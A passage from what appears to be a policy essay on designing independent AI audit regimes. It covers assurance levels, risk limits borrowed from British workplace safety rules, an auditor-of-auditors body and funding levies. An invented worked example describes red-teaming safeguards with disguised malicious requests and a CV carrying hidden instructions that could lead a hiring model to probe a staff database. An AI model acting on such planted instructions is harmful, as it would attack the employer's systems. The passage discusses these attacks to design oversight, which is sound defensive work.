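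| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon, and both dates were uncertain. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A regime that began now could reasonably adopt both recommendations, but it could not honestly promise the public that auditors would detect a developer determined to deceive them.

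Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest developers, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that they might lead a start-up not to launch a product.

The levels could also apply to hiring audits. At level 1, an auditor would calculate impact ratios from a file the employer supplied. At level 2, the auditor would take the records directly from the software and interview recruiters, and could then discover if the employer had left out some applicants. Level 2 is easier to reach for hiring audits than for frontier models, because the necessary records usually exist and auditors can read them with existing technology.

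A finding at any level can go out of date. Developers change filters, instructions and connected tools without changing the underlying model, and a small change may make a dangerous request succeed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes significantly, the finding would lapse or go back for review. Aviation regulators already do something similar when an airline's organisation or activities change.

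Auditors would check different things at different intervals. They might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. The main difficulty is deciding which changes are significant enough to cancel a certificate. Auditors would never finish if every small update counted, but many certificates would be misleading if only new models did.

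The audit methods need regular revision too. As Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### What has to differ

The branches need different rules about who assesses which risks. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, recommends that companies deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses, not systemic risks. This is sensible because a supermarket cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the model's developer cannot see whom the supermarket rejected.

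But developers should remain responsible for foreseeable uses even if their terms of service forbid them. The essay compares AI with cars, whose makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" by drivers even where a contract or the law prohibits it. If a developer knows that many companies use its model to assess people, the developers' branch should include at least a basic bias test.

The timing of an audit should depend on whether a mistake can be corrected. Auditors should test a model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it or uses it widely within the company. Testing a hiring tool before its first use helps, but the best evidence comes from real applicants, so the main audit has to come later. The two kinds of audit also require different qualifications. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic accreditation with extra endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and a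 single regime could add one for employment discrimination.

Whether information is disclosed by default should depend on what kind of information it is. The results of a hiring audit should be public unless there is a good reason to withhold something, such as an applicant's privacy. Instructions for an attack should stay secret unless there is a good reason to share them, such as a company needing them to repair its software.

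### Two kinds of limit

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has used two kinds of limit in one system for decades. One kind protects the individual. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the highest acceptable yearly risk of death as 1 in 1,000 for all but exceptional groups of workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom somebody else has imposed the risk. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

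The other kind of limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

Both limits are necessary because a site can meet one and exceed the other. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 of its 20,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's yearly risk of being killed is 1/2,000 × 100/20,000, or 1 in 400,000, which is far below the individual limit. But the chance of the accident is two and a half times the limit for disasters. A small workshop might instead expose one neighbour to an unacceptable risk without being able to kill 50 people.

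A site should meet separate limits for single deaths and for disasters, so inspectors don't have to decide how many single deaths are as bad as one disaster. The same approach would suit AI audits, which have no common unit of harm. An audit could require a company to meet both a fairness limit and a catastrophe limit, and a good result on one would not excuse a bad result on the other.

HSE calls the British limits guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says that the individual limits rarely matter in practice because most industries keep risks well below them. The disaster limit was harder to enforce. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, inspectors did not at that time force a site to reduce its risk solely because an accident could kill many people. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the disaster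 limit. Even so, such a limit can help inspectors decide which sites to examine most closely.

The disaster limit came from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where investigators studied the risk that industrial sites posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. AI has had no comparable case in which experts estimated the risk of a disaster and elected politicians decided whether to accept it.

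AI also lacks the data to show whether a company meets such a limit. An engineer can estimate how often a valve leaks, where the gas would go and how many people live there. For an AI-assisted attack, an analyst would have to multiply quantities that are mostly unknown:

| Quantity | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the model's safeguards | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
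| Chance that the rest of the attack succeeds and kills 50 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Resulting yearly chance of disaster | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 20 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, and a limit of 1 in 5,000 lies between them, so the analyst could not say whether the company passed. Unlike valves, attackers also react to defences. The only one of the three quantities that auditors can measure at all well is how often attempts get past the safeguards.

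For now, the catastrophe branch should therefore set limits on steps that testers can measure, such as how often safeguards fail, rather than on the chance of the disaster itself. It can also require good practice regardless of any risk estimate, as HSE does when it expects companies to take recognised precautions as a minimum. For example, an AI developer might have to isolate its test systems from the internet without anyone calculating how many deaths that would prevent.

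The developer should not choose these limits alone. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, medicines and aviation industries, government agencies usually define what risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products or facilities meet the requirement.

### One model, two audits

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that is good at reading documents and finding flaws in software. A software company builds a hiring tool on it, and a supermarket chain plans to use the tool to screen job applicants. All the limits and results in this example are invented.

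| | Developers' branch | Hiring branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | An accredited frontier auditor, with security specialists | An accredited employment auditor |
| What they examine | The model, its safeguards and the developer's decisions | The tool's decisions about the chain's applicants |
| When | Before wide internal use, before release, and after significant changes | Before first use, after three months, then yearly and after significant changes |
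| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 200 malicious requests get past the safeguards | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group |
| What the public sees | Scope, assurance level and conclusion | The same, plus the ratios, the number of applicants and any missing data |
| What stays private | Details of software flaws, which go only to the regulator and the makers of the software | Individual applicants' records |

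The frontier auditors begin by testing the model in an isolated network with copies of 100 common programs. The model builds working attacks on 12 of them. The capability threshold is five, so the developer must add stronger safeguards before release.

The auditors then test the safeguards with 600 disguised malicious requests. Nine get through, or 1.5%, which is three times the limit of 0.5%. The developer improves its filter and offers the flaw-finding features only to security companies whose identity it has checked. The auditors write 600 new requests, because the developer could have adjusted its filter to block the old ones. This time none gets through, so the auditors can be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests is below 0.5%. Criminals may think of better disguises, so the auditors also check how quickly the developer notices and blocks suspicious accounts.

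They also test the model for bias, using pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They find no difference in how it treats men and women, and they share the result with companies that build on the model.

The supermarket chain starts using the hiring tool after a satisfactory test on old applications. In three months, 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply. The tool passes 500 of the men (25%) and 375 of the women (18.75%), so the women's impact ratio is 18.75/25, or 0.75. This regime, unlike New York's law, requires the chain to stop relying on the tool until somebody fixes it.

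The employment auditor finds that the model marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, which are more common among the women because some have cared for children. The frontier auditors missed this because none of their matched applications contained a gap. The software company changes the tool to ignore gaps. When the tool processes the same applications again, 460 women pass and the number of men stays at 500, so the ratio rises to 0.92.

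Other companies have built hiring tools on the same model, so the auditor reports the fault to the shared incident office. The office alerts the developer and the auditors of the other tools, and the frontier auditors add work-history gaps to their bias test.

Neither test covered instructions hidden in the files that applicants send to the tool. Someone could write a CV that tells the model to look for flaws in the chain's staff database. The frontier auditors tested requests that users typed, and the employment auditor looked at who passed. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts that are safe separately can become unsafe together. A review of the whole organisation would show that the hiring tool can reach the staff database, and the chain could then disconnect the two.

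Six months later, the developer updates the model. Both findings depended on the old version, so both auditors receive a notice. The frontier auditors repeat their automated tests before the developer releases the update. The employment auditor runs the old and new versions on stored applications before the chain switches to the new one. If the developers' branch is late, the hiring branch can keep the chain on the old version until the frontier auditors finish.

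Manheim and colleagues want an audit standards board to design three layers of audit, covering the system, the organisations' governance and the application. The case uses all three. Real cases would be messier, because the cause of a low ratio is often hard to find and the software company might argue that work history is relevant to the job. A court or regulator would then have to decide whether it is.

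### Overseeing the auditors

An auditor who carelessly misses the work-history problem should face consequences. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would set minimum standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine or disqualify those who seriously break the rules. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions.

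That check would be useful in both branches, but for different reasons. Two employment auditors with the same records should calculate almost identical ratios, so a large difference suggests a mistake. Two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities might honestly disagree because one is better at bringing out what the model can do. The overseer could learn from these disagreements which methods work.

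An AI overseer would probably need more than the $10 million a year that the US centre for testing advanced models receives. The PCAOB has a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), but an AI overseer could operate on much less because it would supervise far fewer auditors at first.

The PCAOB's recent history also shows how an overseer can weaken without a change to the law that created it. In June 2026 the board proposed to drop several quality-control rules from 2024. One would have required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. There may be good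 reasons for either change, but both would remove an outside or dissenting view.

The law that sets up an AI overseer should therefore spell out the overseer's most important duties, including inspections in both branches, so that new leaders cannot drop them. Brundage and colleagues want many of the overseer's board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest that several governments could appoint and remove members so that no single government controls it. Sharing these powers would make the overseer more credible abroad, but the US Congress may well refuse to give foreign governments a say over who audits American companies.

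### Secrecy or public participation

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that outsiders with relevant expertise should help decide where and how to reduce risks, because AI companies lack both the knowledge and the legitimacy to decide alone. People rejected by a hiring tool, for example, may know about harms that its maker never considered. But it would be dangerous to discuss a new method of making a pathogen at a public meeting.

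One option is to let the public help decide which risks auditors examine and how often safeguards may fail, while only specialists see the dangerous details of each audit. This is easy to defend, but people may not trust a "pass" they cannot check.

A second option is to give a few representatives of affected groups confidential access. They could check whether the auditors asked the right questions, but they could not tell the people they represent everything they learned. A third is to delay publication, for instance until a software maker has repaired a flaw. Delay works well for repairable flaws but poorly for biological information, which may stay dangerous indefinitely.

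A single regime could use all three, as long as someone other than the company decides what stays secret. Not every participant would need to see all the information. The Knight essay cites child sexual abuse material as a harm that several institutions already tackle together, each contributing different expertise and authority.

### Dividing the effort

Limits that apply separately remove the need to compare present harms with future risks in each audit, but the overseer still has to divide its own staff. Suppose it has 100 people to write standards and inspect auditors. There are at least four ways to divide them:

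- The board decides every year. It can respond quickly to new evidence, but a new board could abandon one branch, as the British government dropped bias from its institute's work.
- The law gives each branch half. Neither can disappear, but there is no particular reason to think that half is right.
- The law lists the audits that must take place, and staff go where the list requires. This is predictable, but the list may soon be out of date.
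- The law guarantees each branch a minimum, and the board allocates the rest.

Guaranteeing each branch a minimum staff seems the best compromise. Each would have at least 30 people, and the board could reassign the other 40 each year but would have to publish its reasons. In a year with a wave of AI-run cyberattacks, the developers' branch could grow to 70 without leaving hiring audits unsupervised.

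The minimum should be set in staff time or money, not in the number of standards or audits. One level-2 audit of a frontier developer, at $1 million, costs as much as 50 hiring audits at an invented price of $20,000. Requiring equal numbers of audits would therefore give almost all the money to the developers' branch, while requiring equal spending would produce 50 times as many hiring audits. Neither result is unfair in itself, because there are far more employers than frontier developers.

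The board could allocate the flexible part of the budget by checking where the last few staff it added are still finding serious problems. But a lack of findings can also mean that inspections are deterring bad work, or that inspectors are looking in the wrong place, so the board would have to use judgement. People who care most about one branch will sometimes think it judged badly. A guaranteed share also doesn't protect either branch if the legislature cuts the whole budget.

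### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. But they would require funding from another source for level 3 audits.

Insurers could pay to have AI risks assessed, since they lose money if they underestimate them. This might work for ordinary losses, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's data. It would work less well for catastrophes and for harms that victims don't notice. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion of damage has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. It also has little reason to look for discrimination if the victims never find out and so never sue.

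Business customers could pay for audits of the models they rely on, but each would rather let another customer pay and then read the results. Governments could fund audits from taxes, which would make auditors financially independent of the companies they audit but expose them to budget cuts.

A compulsory levy, with a public body choosing the auditors, avoids most of these problems. Suppose 15 frontier developers have combined revenue of $60 billion a year. A levy of 0.05% would raise $30 million, enough to pay for a $1 million audit of each and leave $15 million for higher assurance levels and the overseer. A levy on revenue would miss a company that trains powerful models but sells nothing, so the formula should also count spending on computing power.

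The hiring branch needs a different formula, because even a fixed fee of $20,000 could be too much for a small employer. The regime could instead charge the makers of hiring software a few cents for each application their tools process. At five cents each, 100 million applications would raise $5 million, enough for 250 audits at $20,000 each. The public body could choose some employers to audit at random and others because of complaints or earlier bad results. The others would go without a full audit that year, but no employer could pick a lenient auditor or hide a bad report.
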